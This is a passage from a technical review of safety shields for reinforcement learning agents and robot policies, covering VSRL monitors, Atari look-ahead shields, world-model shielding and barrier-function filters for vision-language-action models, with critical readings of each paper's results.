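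Suppose the symbolic state for the car at the stop sign records only whether the sign is within 10 m, and the monitor permits acceleration whenever it isn't. Two cars are 12 m from the sign, one travelling at 6 m/s and the other at 12 m/s. The monitor lets both accelerate for half a second. The slower car then has 8.75 m left and needs 6.125 m to stop, while the faster one has 5.75 m left and needs 21 m. The monitor requires braking only at this point. It should have required the faster car to brake while it was still more than 18 m away, but the symbolic state didn't include speed, so the monitor couldn't distinguish that car from the slower one.

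An action is safe in a symbolic state only if it is safe in every real situation that shares that state. If the symbolic state doesn't include speed, a designer can satisfy this condition by assuming the car is always at top speed. For a top speed of 30 m/s, the monitor must require braking from at least 112.5 m away, even when the car is moving slowly. More accurate detection of the sign wouldn't help. In Car Racing, too, the shield did no worse with noisy sensors, scoring 0.82 and 0.51.

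This explains why the shield failed to prevent violations, but not why it caused more of them. Yang and colleagues argue that when the sensors are insufficient, an agent has to act a little unsafely to learn. The shield may have caused violations by delaying turns. A fast car drifts right in a left-hand bend, so it has to turn left early, close to the inner grass. The monitor rejects that turn until the left side is clear, by which time the car may already be sliding wide. The experiment doesn't test this, and the mismatch between the policy that acted and the policy that learned may also have contributed.

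The rule was still useful as advice. Yang and colleagues' own method, which weights actions by their probability of safety, scored 0.21 and 0.17 with the same three sensors. A version that kept the safety loss but dropped the shield scored 0.14 and 0.20. They also tried a VSRL variant that accepted any action half the time, which scored 0.47 and 0.45 with noisy sensors. This is weak evidence for relaxing the shield, because they picked the best of eight settings and the others varied erratically.

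Yang and colleagues counted contact with the grass, not actions that the monitor rejects. The original VSRL would probably have avoided this mistake, since Hunt and colleagues gave their monitors speed and heading in the tasks with continuous motion. But any monitor contains assumptions about motion. Fulton and colleagues point out that if the differential equations don't describe the car adequately, the test derived from them is wrong.

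### Using the game as its own model

When nobody can write down the equations of motion, a shield may be able to test actions in the environment's own software. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) does this for Atari games, whose rules of motion are hidden inside the game programs.

Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some are general, such as not losing a life. Others are specific to one game, such as avoiding cars in Freeway, staying on the court in Double Dunk and not letting the gun overheat in Assault. A short program checks each property from the score, the number of lives or the colours of certain pixels. This keeps the rules readable, but they warn that the pixel checks are laborious to write and the most prone to mistakes.

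They first tested seven kinds of trained agent without a shield, starting each game in 30 slightly different ways. All 30 runs satisfied the property in only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property. Of the 43 properties, 24 were broken by every kind of agent. One of these was that the gun must not overheat, which an agent can always ensure by not firing.

The bounded-prescience shield simulates the game a fixed number of steps ahead before each action. It permits an action if at least one continuation stays safe for all those steps, and carries out the permitted action that the agent rates highest. If no action is permitted, the shield carries out the agent's original choice. With 18 possible actions, looking five steps ahead could require checking 1.9 million sequences. The shield usually checks far fewer because it tries the agent's plan first and searches for alternatives only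 if that plan leads to a violation.

Giacobbe and colleagues gave this shield, with a five-step horizon, to agents trained with two algorithms, DQN and IQN. Both then obeyed every "shallow" property, meaning one whose violation an agent can still avoid by changing its behaviour within the last 10 frames, in all 30 runs. The shield didn't help with problems that start earlier, as in Bowling, where the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after a bad throw. For 26 of the 43 properties with DQN and 21 with IQN, every run violated the property with or without the shield.

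The guarantee is exact, but it covers only five steps. If a safe five-step path exists, the agent takes the first step of that path, but the path may lead to a state from which every continuation is unsafe. In these experiments, the agents also used the shield only after training, so it prevented none of their violations during training.

This method needs privileged access to the environment so that it can save the game's complete state, try several futures in a copy that behaves exactly like the original, and return to where it started. This is easy on an Atari console, because the state fits in 128 bytes of memory and a few registers and timers. A robot can't undo a collision and choose a different action. It could look ahead in a simulator, but the simulator would be another dynamics model that might be wrong.

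### Looking ahead in a learned model

An agent can also learn its own simulator, called a world model. Its neural networks compress each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predict how that state will change after each action. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, which uses a world model to look ahead.

The numbers in a latent state have no names, so an engineer can't write a rule about the coyote's position over them. The rule stays outside the model instead. After each real step, the environment reports whether the agent has broken it, and a classifier learns to predict this label from the latent state. The shield then works as follows:

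1. Start from the current latent state and the action that the policy proposes.
2. Simulate a number of possible futures in the world model, following the policy with some random variation.
3. Use the classifier to check each future for violations.
4. If the share of futures with a violation exceeds a threshold, try other actions until one leads to a safe future. If none does, act at random.

At the start of training, both the model and the classifier are useless. If the classifier labeled every state unsafe, the shield would interfere constantly and the agent might never gather the experience needed to correct the classifier. He et al. therefore introduce the shield gradually. In their grid worlds, it was off for the first 10 episodes, then on for every third episode, then for every second one, and always on after episode 30. Agents trained on this schedule consistently earned more reward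 during their first 100 episodes than agents shielded from the start.

He and colleagues compared the method with an unshielded agent and with a shield that looked ahead in the real simulator. In the grid worlds, the agent learned from images and had to reach targets without entering red squares. In the cliff task, the agent received the car's speed and distance from the edge as numbers, and the controls sometimes stuck, repeating the previous action. The table gives the total violations during training, averaged over five agents.

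| Task | No shield | Latent shield | Simulator shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Randomly generated grids | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 |

On the randomly generated grids, the reduction in violations during training was small compared with the variation between agents, but in testing the latent shield reduced violations from 33.7 per episode to 4.5. The cliff results show that a correct simulator doesn't guarantee zero violations in a random world, at least when the shield, like this one, samples possible futures and rounds the agent's actions to four values.

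He et al. acknowledge that the agent has to visit unsafe states to learn what they look like, unless it can train on existing data first. The agent with the simulator shield never entered a red square, and they suggest this may be why its world model made less accurate predictions. A learned shield therefore can't prevent all violations from the first step, whereas VSRL can under its assumptions.

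### Adding a safety critic

The latent shield simulated only two steps ahead in the grids and six in the cliff task. Longer simulations accumulate errors because each prediction starts from the previous one. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a safety critic, a network that estimates how much danger lies beyond the end of each simulation.

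The method has two policies. The task policy tries to earn reward, while the safe policy ignores reward and minimises a cost. The cost $c_t$ is a fixed number $C$ when the agent breaks the rule and zero otherwise. Before each action, the shield simulates $m$ futures of $H$ steps under the task policy, and gives each one a total cost:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^{t-1} c_t + \min\big(v_1(s_H),\, v_2(s_H)\big)$$

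The first term is the cost that the world model predicts over the simulated steps. The second is the critic's estimate of the cost from the final state $s_H$ onward. A future passes if its cost is below $\gamma^{T-1}C$, the cost of a single violation at step $T$. The critic can thus extend the look-ahead of a 15-step simulation to 30 steps.

If $\tilde\mu$ is the share of futures that pass, the shield accepts the proposed action when

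$$\tilde\mu \ge 1 - \Delta + \epsilon$$

Here $\Delta$ is the permitted risk of a violation within the look-ahead, and $\epsilon$ allows for error in the estimate. Goodall and Belardinelli set $\Delta$ to 0.1, $\epsilon$ to 0.09 and $m$ to 512, so at most five of the 512 futures may fail. If more fail, the safe policy chooses the action. The shield doesn't check that action, so the agent's safety depends on how well the safe policy has learned.

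The shield takes the lower of the danger estimates from two critics, $v_1$ and $v_2$. This prevents overestimates of danger from making the agent too cautious, but it also means the shield uses the more optimistic estimate when the critics disagree.

Using an average cost can also let a dangerous future pass the check. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method with a discount factor of 0.999. With a look-ahead of 30 steps, the cutoff is then about 97% of $C$, so the critic changes the result only when its estimate implies that a violation is nearly certain. Suppose a simulated future contains no violation but ends in a state from which the agent has a 90% chance of breaking the rule almost immediately. An accurate critic values that state at about $0.9C$, so the future passes.

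### What the sampling bound requires

Simulating more futures makes the estimate more reliable. If the simulator were perfect, the estimate would be within $\epsilon$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\delta$ whenever

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With 512 futures and an $\epsilon$ of 0.09, the chance of a larger error is only about 1 in 2,000.

For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli require four times as many futures for the same confidence. With 512 futures, the confidence falls to about 75%, and reaching 95% would take 911. They also assume that, at every step, the model's probability for any event one step ahead is within $\epsilon/n$ of the true probability, where $n$ is the number of steps. Over 15 steps, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.006.

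Even this limit appears to be about twice as large as it should be. If each step carries a 0.6% chance of a violation that the model misses completely, the true risk over 15 steps is 8.6%, but the model predicts zero. The proof assumes that the model's errors shift the estimate by at most 4.5 percentage points, not 8.6. That is half of $\epsilon$, with the other half left for sampling error. Halving the permitted difference to 0.003 would fix the proof.

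The larger difficulty is that nobody can check this condition for a neural network trained on game images. Goodall and Belardinelli give a bound for small worlds where the agent can count outcomes. In a grid with five actions and four possible next positions, reaching an accuracy of 0.006 with 95% confidence would take about 3 million tries of each action in each cell. The theorem therefore supports their shield for Atari games only loosely, in that training pushes the model towards the required accuracy. They acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, when all components are still inaccurate.

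### Results in five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on five games, using safety labels from Giacobbe and colleagues. The rules are readable formulas, such as the one for Seaquest, where the submarine must not surface without a diver, run out of oxygen or get hit by an enemy. The last condition covers the enemies that Georgescu and colleagues left out of their symbolic model of the game. The world model can learn how enemies move without anyone describing them, as long as each hit is labeled.

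The table compares DreamerV3, a standard world-model agent, with and without the shield. "Penalty" is a version of DreamerV3 that adjusts a penalty for violations as it learns. Each agent trained for 10 million steps.

| Game | Violations: no shield | Penalty | Shield | Best score: no shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
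| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by 21% (Enduro) to 97% (Kung-Fu Master). It didn't noticeably lower the best score in any, probably because breaking these rules usually costs points or lives. The result might be different in a game like Road Runner, where the bird can gain points by dying.

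All these figures come from single training runs, and each best score comes from a single episode, so they are weak evidence. In Seaquest, for example, the best score changed in opposite directions in two versions of the method. In the earlier version, the shield cut violations from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040. In the later version, the best score rose thirtyfold. In Enduro, Rainbow, an older algorithm without any safety mechanism, had 108,000 violations, fewer than the shielded agent.

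The large reductions in Double Dunk and Kung-Fu Master are harder to attribute to chance. But even the safest run included more than 10,000 violations, so this method suits training in a simulator much better than training on a machine that can break. The method also makes the shield's decisions harder to inspect, because the predictions come from a network with no readable equations. An engineer can still read the rule about surfacing, and can decode a simulated future into pictures to see why the shield intervened.

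### Correcting a symbolic model

A wrong symbolic model is easier to correct than a wrong neural network, because each equation has a meaning. Fulton and colleagues argue that a system should keep checking its modelling assumptions while it runs. The model monitor can do this by comparing each observed movement with the equations, but it is difficult to decide what to do after a mismatch.

One option is to keep the old model and train the agent to reduce the difference between what the model predicts and what happens. Fulton and colleagues found that this seems to work when errors are small and occasional, but they consider it unprincipled. They prefer to build a new model that explains the observations and derive new safety constraints from it. FOSSIL+, their modified version of FOSSIL, starts with a list of actions and learns what each one does.

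A rule such as "don't move right when the coyote is less than 31 units away" depends on how far the bird and the coyote can move in one step. If the designer guessed those distances wrong, the number 31 is wrong too. According to Fulton and colleagues, FOSSIL+ produced far better constraints than those based on assumptions made in advance. They call the experiments exploratory, and they report cumulative reward but not the number of violations. The constraints stay readable, but an agent that doesn't yet know what an action does has to try it, and the first attempt is safe only where an unexpected result would do no harm.

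*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* takes a more cautious approach and prepares several models before the agent starts. An engineer begins with one verified model and applies updates that change the equations, the controller and the proof together, so each new model has a valid proof. While running, the agent takes only actions that are allowed under every remaining model. After each step, it discards the models that are inconsistent with what happened.

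Suppose the car at the stop sign doesn't know the state of the road. It has three models, in which it can brake at 4, 2 or 1 m/s². It is travelling at 6 m/s and is 20 m from the sign. To accelerate for half a second and then stop, it would need 9.375 m under the first model, 15.5 m under the second and 27.75 m under the third. The third distance is more than 20 m, so the car brakes. The models predict that its speed after half a second will be 4, 5 or 5.5 m/s. If the car measures 5 m/s, it can rule out the first and third models. It is now 17.25 m from the sign and needs 11.75 m under the second model, so it may accelerate. It could not have done so if the third model had remained, because it would have needed 20.75 m.

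A refined version of the algorithm chooses actions to help rule out models. In the example, braking early is a harmless experiment that soon gives the car more freedom.

If one of the models is correct and its monitor accepts every movement it predicts, the agent never discards that model. Every action then satisfies that model's proof, so the agent can learn without violating the safety constraints. The method also needs at least one action that all the remaining models permit, which here is braking. The guarantee no longer depends on a particular model being right, but it fails if they are all wrong. It can also fail if the road changes, because a car that discards the icy model on a dry road won't have it when it reaches a patch of ice.

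Discarding models is risky when speed is estimated from camera images. The predicted speeds in the example differ by as little as 0.5 m/s, while position errors of 10 cm in successive images can produce a speed error of 2 m/s. An exact comparison might therefore discard the correct model because of a bad measurement. A tolerance wide enough to prevent this would keep all three models, and the car would have to keep driving as though the road were icy.

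The stop-sign proof holds for every positive braking strength $b$, so it also allows an approach without a fixed list of models. A car could start with a very low value for $b$, measure how well it brakes, and raise the value as evidence accumulates, without needing a new proof. Because the measurements are noisy, the new value would hold only with some level of confidence, such as 99%, and the safety guarantee would become probabilistic too. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' robust shields, which use sets of transition probabilities estimated from data, have a similar probabilistic guarantee.

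### Learned models that only choose among safe actions

A learned model does less harm if its mistakes can affect only the reward. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* uses a supplied safety model and a fallback controller together to determine which actions are permitted, and uses the learned model only to help choose among them.

The shield first checks whether the agent's current plan stays safe for the next $N$ steps. If it doesn't, the shield temporarily copies the agent's action values for nearby states and updates the copy by simulating many short moves in the learned model with the safety rule active. The agent picks an action using the updated values, and the safety model checks that action before the agent takes it. A poor learned model might send the agent on a detour, but it can't override the final check.

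In one test, an agent learned a route through a small grid, and the researchers then blocked that route with new obstacles. Without a shield, the agent hit them. With a simple shield that replaced dangerous moves with stopping, the agent stayed safe but never reached the goal. With one-step prediction, it found a way around without retraining and took about 6% more steps than the best route. Each decision took an average of 1.15 seconds with one-step prediction and 1.76 seconds with two-step prediction.

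In these experiments, the agent trained without a shield and received a penalty for each collision, so the hard guarantee applied only after training. The safety model received the exact positions of the obstacles, and the argument that the agent will find the best route depends on the obstacles staying still. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. The test grids had only 36 or 49 cells, so a shield that avoided every possible position would have to rule out more than half the grid.

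## Application to robots that act from camera images

VSRL learned from simple drawings with a few known types of object. Many recent robots run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", into movements. A VLA is an end-to-end policy, but it usually learns by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from reward. Engineers can still put a shield between a trained VLA and the robot's motors. Most systems that do this leave the VLA's training unchanged, so the policy never learns to work with its shield.

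### A barrier around one obstacle

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe a shield of this kind called AEGIS. Suppose a robot arm has to put a bowl on a cabinet and a milk carton stands in the way. AEGIS works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and the image and names the most critical obstacle, for example "red milk carton".
2. An object detector that accepts text finds the carton in the image.
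3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the carton's pixels into points in three dimensions. AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, then keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains these points. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper.
5. At every step, the VLA proposes a movement, and AEGIS changes it as little as possible to keep the ellipsoids apart.

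The first four steps are a grounding map, and the fifth is action projection. The rule in the fifth step uses a control barrier function $h$, here the gap between the ellipsoids, which is positive as long as they don't touch. Every movement must satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -10\,h$$

Suppose the gripper is moving straight toward the carton at 20 cm/s. When the gap is 5 cm, the speed limit is 50 cm/s, so AEGIS does nothing. At 1 cm the limit is 10 cm/s, so AEGIS halves the approach speed. AEGIS runs 20 times a second, and at the speed limit the gap halves between checks, so it never reaches zero. Unlike the stop-sign test, this rule doesn't include a braking distance, because AEGIS assumes that the arm reaches the commanded speed at once, which is reasonable for a slow, light arm but not for a car.

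Hu and colleagues built the SafeLIBERO benchmark by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tabletop tasks at two levels of difficulty. The VLA π0.5 avoided all collisions in 17.1% of the benchmark's 1,600 episodes by itself and in 68.9% with AEGIS. AEGIS also raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked things over in front of the object it needed, but on the longest tasks success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

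Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if AEGIS has picked the right obstacle and the ellipsoids enclose both bodies completely, but about three episodes in ten still included a collision. Step 3 can break the second condition by discarding points that belong to a corner of the carton. The theorem also doesn't cover a second obstacle or the robot's elbow.

### Protecting the whole arm

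According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), filters that use vision-language models to name obstacles also can't follow moving ones, because the models are too slow to run in the control loop and are queried only at the start of an episode. The paper instead uses a few of the VLA's attention heads, parts of the model that weight different regions of the image. These heads reliably locate the object that the policy is about to approach, and the filter treats the rest of the scene as obstacles. This default is safer than VSRL's because unnamed objects also count as obstacles.

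*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) also treats everything except the task's targets as an obstacle. It divides the workspace into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation, $\nabla^2 h = f$ with $f$ negative, over the free space, with $h = 0$ on every obstacle's surface. The solution $h$ is smooth and positive throughout the free space, so it can serve as a barrier function for clutter of any shape. The system applies the barrier condition to hundreds of points spread over the robot's arm and any object it is holding.

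Wilkinson and colleagues compared this system with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, using a more thorough collision check. They gave AEGIS the correct name of the obstacle, so it no longer depended on the vision-language model. "Safe success" means the robot finished the task without a collision.

| Method | No collision | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
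| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA collided in a third as many episodes as AEGIS, but its rate of safe success was about the same. Most of its extra safety therefore came in episodes where the robot didn't finish the task. Some of these failures happened when the policy tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Even when AEGIS was given the name of the right obstacle, it still collided in 27% of episodes, which suggests that misnaming was not its main problem.

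When the filter ignored the object the robot was holding, the share of episodes without a collision fell by 14.5 percentage points. A bottle in the gripper in effect lengthens the arm, and a safety model written for the empty gripper doesn't include the extra length.

Wilkinson and colleagues also tested VLPSA on a real arm that had learned from 430 demonstrations without obstacles to put a banana in a bowl. In one continuous trial, the arm completed the task twice while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. This shows that the calculation is fast enough for a real robot, but they report no collision rate for the hardware. The setup used two laser scanners as well as two stereo cameras, so the trial doesn't show that cameras alone would be enough.

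### Correcting a plan before it is finished

If a filter checks only the next movement, the arm may stop in front of the carton while the VLA keeps outputting forward movements, even though there is a path around the carton.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the barrier rule to a whole plan. The VLA, π0.5, plans ten movements at a time, starting from random numbers and refining them over ten rounds. After each round, the system adds up the planned movements to predict where the gripper will be at each step. If the plan breaks the barrier rule anywhere, the system makes the smallest correction that fixes it. The next round starts from the corrected plan, so the VLA can adapt the rest of its movements to the correction.

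On SafeLIBERO, the robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks. English and colleagues compare this with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS when the robot could move the gripper but not rotate it. On the longest tasks, success was 76.8%, against 43.8% for AEGIS. But their system took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while the AEGIS figures match those that Hu and colleagues published for their camera-based version. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from planning ahead and how much from knowing the obstacles' exact positions. Even with exact positions, about one episode in six included a collision, partly because the barrier protected only the gripper.

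All three groups added their filter to a policy that had been trained without it. Hu and colleagues report that AEGIS can push the arm into unfamiliar positions, such as higher above the table than in the demonstrations, where the VLA behaves erratically. The VLA could learn to handle these positions if it were fine-tuned by reinforcement learning with the barrier active, much as VSRL trains its policy with a shield, but none of the groups tried this.

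### Training a policy to recognise danger

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) fine-tunes VLAs by reinforcement learning, but without an explicit list of objects. It relies on a safety critic, a network that learns during training to predict whether the robot can still avoid danger. Despite its name, ShieldVLA has no shield when the robot is in use.

The critic starts from a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For each state and action, it estimates the smallest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on. Suppose a robot is 50 cm from a table but moving so fast that it needs 70 cm to stop. Its margin is now +50 cm, but the best it can achieve is −20 cm, so it is already in trouble. When the next state $s'$ is known, the critic learns this from the relation

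$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

This is similar to working backwards from the unsafe states of a finite model, except that a neural network learns the values from experience.

The policy then trains only to earn reward when the critic's value $Q$ is above a threshold, and only to raise $Q$ otherwise. When Tayal and Nambi instead used the same critic as an ordinary penalty in a test on a simulated wheeled robot, safe success fell from 54% to 33%, and the average safety cost per episode rose from 6.9 to 7.8.

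The margin comes from a vision-language model. For the wheeled robot, the model scored each training image on five questions: how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is moving towards it, whether they are touching, how much of the obstacle is hidden, and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. Tayal and Nambi weighted the answers by hand, then used each episode's label, safe or unsafe, to convert the total into a margin. These labels are easy to collect but crude, since a collision in the last second marks every earlier image in the episode as unsafe.

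The table compares ShieldVLA with SafeVLA, an earlier method that penalizes average safety cost. Each figure comes from 200 simulated episodes, and an episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without a violation.

| Task | SafeVLA: safe success | ShieldVLA: safe success | SafeVLA: cost | ShieldVLA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
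| Indoor navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Fetching objects | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Reaching with an arm | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

ShieldVLA did better on every task. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the average calculated from these figures is 47% across the five tasks, or 55% if the costs are summed first. More importantly, none of the costs is zero. The method also learns from violations during training, so it doesn't enforce a hard constraint at any stage.

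### Safe actions that lead nowhere

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, argue that checking an action's safety is not enough because a safe action may leave the policy with no safe way to finish the task. They call this a safe dead end. Unlike in a stuck state, the robot may still have many permitted actions.

Their method, feasible-future decoding, keeps the VLA unchanged and reconsiders its choice of action. In the simplest version of their theory, the score of an action $a$ is

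$$\text{score}(a) = \pi(a) \times \Pr[\text{the policy finishes the task safely after } a]$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the VLA gives the action. If the VLA prefers going forward (70%) to turning (20%), but has a 10% chance of finishing safely after going forward and a 60% chance after turning, the scores are 0.07 and 0.12. The robot should turn. The second factor depends on the VLA's own abilities. It can be zero even when a better policy could finish safely from the same place.

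Estimating that factor would require simulating many futures before each action. The main system that Nguyen and colleagues tested, VICS-G, uses hand-designed scores instead. It intervenes mostly when the VLA is about to repeat an action that recently failed or led to a collision. It then ranks the VLA's original choice alongside up to 12 of the VLA's most likely actions. VICS-G receives safety costs from the simulator, which a real robot would have to obtain elsewhere.

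The table shows two of the six simulated settings. The "next-step safety" method scores each action by the VLA's preference and the action's immediate safety, but not by whether the robot can finish the task.

| Method | Finding an object: success | Cost | Fetching an object: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 78.0% | 7.97 | 48.8% | 15.05 |
| Next-step safety | 67.5% | 0.93 | 30.8% | 2.97 |
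| VICS-G | 75.5% | 3.39 | 51.2% | 10.78 |

Looking only at the next step gave by far the lowest cost, but the robot finished fewer tasks and its episodes were shorter. VICS-G kept the success rate within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's in all six settings and reduced cost by 1.9% to 57.5%.

These results support the argument that a robot can have low cost without finishing its tasks, but they are weaker evidence for the theory. When Nguyen and colleagues removed only the term that stands in for future safety, average cost was higher in four settings but not in the other two. Much of the benefit may therefore come from not repeating mistakes. In a more direct test, the system simulated a few futures at one decision in each episode, which raised safe successes from 48 to 52 out of 172.

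Nguyen and colleagues also added symbolic rules about which actions were eligible. On the fetching task, the rules lowered cost by 46% for the original VLA but raised it by 38% for a version that had already received safety training. Rules that help one policy may therefore need retesting after the policy is updated.

### Danger signals from a frozen model

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, use a vision-language model to warn of danger during training. In methods such as PPO-Lagrangian, the penalty weight $\lambda$ rises only after collisions have pushed the agent over its cost limit. Tetteh and Fleming add a score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. They compare each image with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", without training CLIP any further. With their settings, the update is

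$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.035\,(J_C - 25) + 0.01\,(\bar c - 0.5)$$

Here $J_C$ is the average cost of an episode, 25 is the limit, and $\bar c$ is the average danger score, between 0 and 1.

As written, this formula gives the warning very little influence. At a cost of 40, the first term adds 0.525 to the penalty weight, while the second adds at most 0.005. In the hardest racing task, removing the second term raised the cost only from 40.2 to 40.7. The update also happens between training batches, so a high danger score can't prevent the predicted collision.

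Other parts of the method had larger effects. The method also used CLIP to reward the agent for images that matched descriptions of good driving, and reduced CLIP's influence when its output was uncertain. With this adjustment, the average cost fell to 22.5, within the limit, but the return fell from 63.8 to 31.8. The standard method without CLIP had a return of only 0.7 and a cost of 55.8.

In a separate driving simulator, the share of test episodes that exceeded four times the cost limit fell from 41% to 26% in medium traffic. It rose from 30% to 35% in easy traffic and barely changed in hard traffic. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that crashes in medium traffic follow several moments of visible warning. Their racing policy reads 64 measurements of the car and its surroundings and uses images only for CLIP's scores, so it isn't a VLA.

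### What engineers still have to specify

Each approach requires human judgement about safety. For a barrier filter, engineers supply the robot's shape, the approach-speed rule and a way to decide which objects the robot may touch. They supply questions and weights for ShieldVLA, and sentences and thresholds for Tetteh and Fleming's method. The geometric choices are easier to check, because an engineer can measure whether an ellipsoid covers the gripper but has to train a policy to find out whether proximity should have a weight of 5 or 8.

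The guarantees differ more sharply. A barrier filter keeps the protected parts of the robot from hitting the modelled obstacles if its perception is accurate and the arm follows its commands. The collision rates show that these conditions often fail, but engineers can then find out which one failed and fix it. The learned methods offer no comparable guarantee for the robot's behaviour. Tayal and Nambi prove that their critic's equation has a single correct solution in small worlds, but this proof doesn't bound the error of a network trained on images.

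The published results don't show which approach reduces task success less, because the barrier filters and the learned methods were tested on different benchmarks. Results also vary between studies that use the same benchmark. On the fetching task, SafeVLA had an average cost of 8.98 in Tayal and Nambi's experiments and 3.47 in those of Nguyen and colleagues.

In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison, though with a conventional motion planner instead of a barrier filter. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. In simulated tasks where the model had to avoid a human hand holding an unfamiliar object, it succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and collided in 10%. The planner, which received the exact positions, succeeded in 87% and never collided. Explicit geometry works well when the positions are right, so much of the remaining difficulty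 is getting them from images.

Some harms depend on more than geometry. An image can show a cup's shape but leave its weight and friction uncertain (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). Other harms depend on what an object means to people. A rule against putting a knife near a child can be written as a barrier function that keeps the blade at least a metre from any child while the robot is holding the knife. But someone has to think of the rule, and the system has to recognise both the knife and the child. AEGIS would be a poor fit for this task because it protects obstacles only from the gripper, not from the blade. VLPSA would keep the blade from touching the child but could allow the robot to put the knife down within the child's reach.

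A vision-language model could judge such a scene without a rule for every object, but current evidence gives little reason to rely on its judgement alone. Cui and colleagues gave two models scenes paired with hazardous instructions and asked whether each instruction was safe to carry out. The models refused 80% and 56% of the openly malicious instructions, but only 20% and 36% of those whose danger was less obvious. Newer models may do better. The test counted only refusals of hazardous instructions, so a model that refused every instruction would have scored 100%.

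A designer could combine the two approaches by having a vision-language model choose the objects and distances while a barrier function enforces them. AEGIS already does this in a limited way, since its vision-language model chooses the obstacle. In the combined design, the barrier would enforce whatever the model chose, including a distance that was too short.
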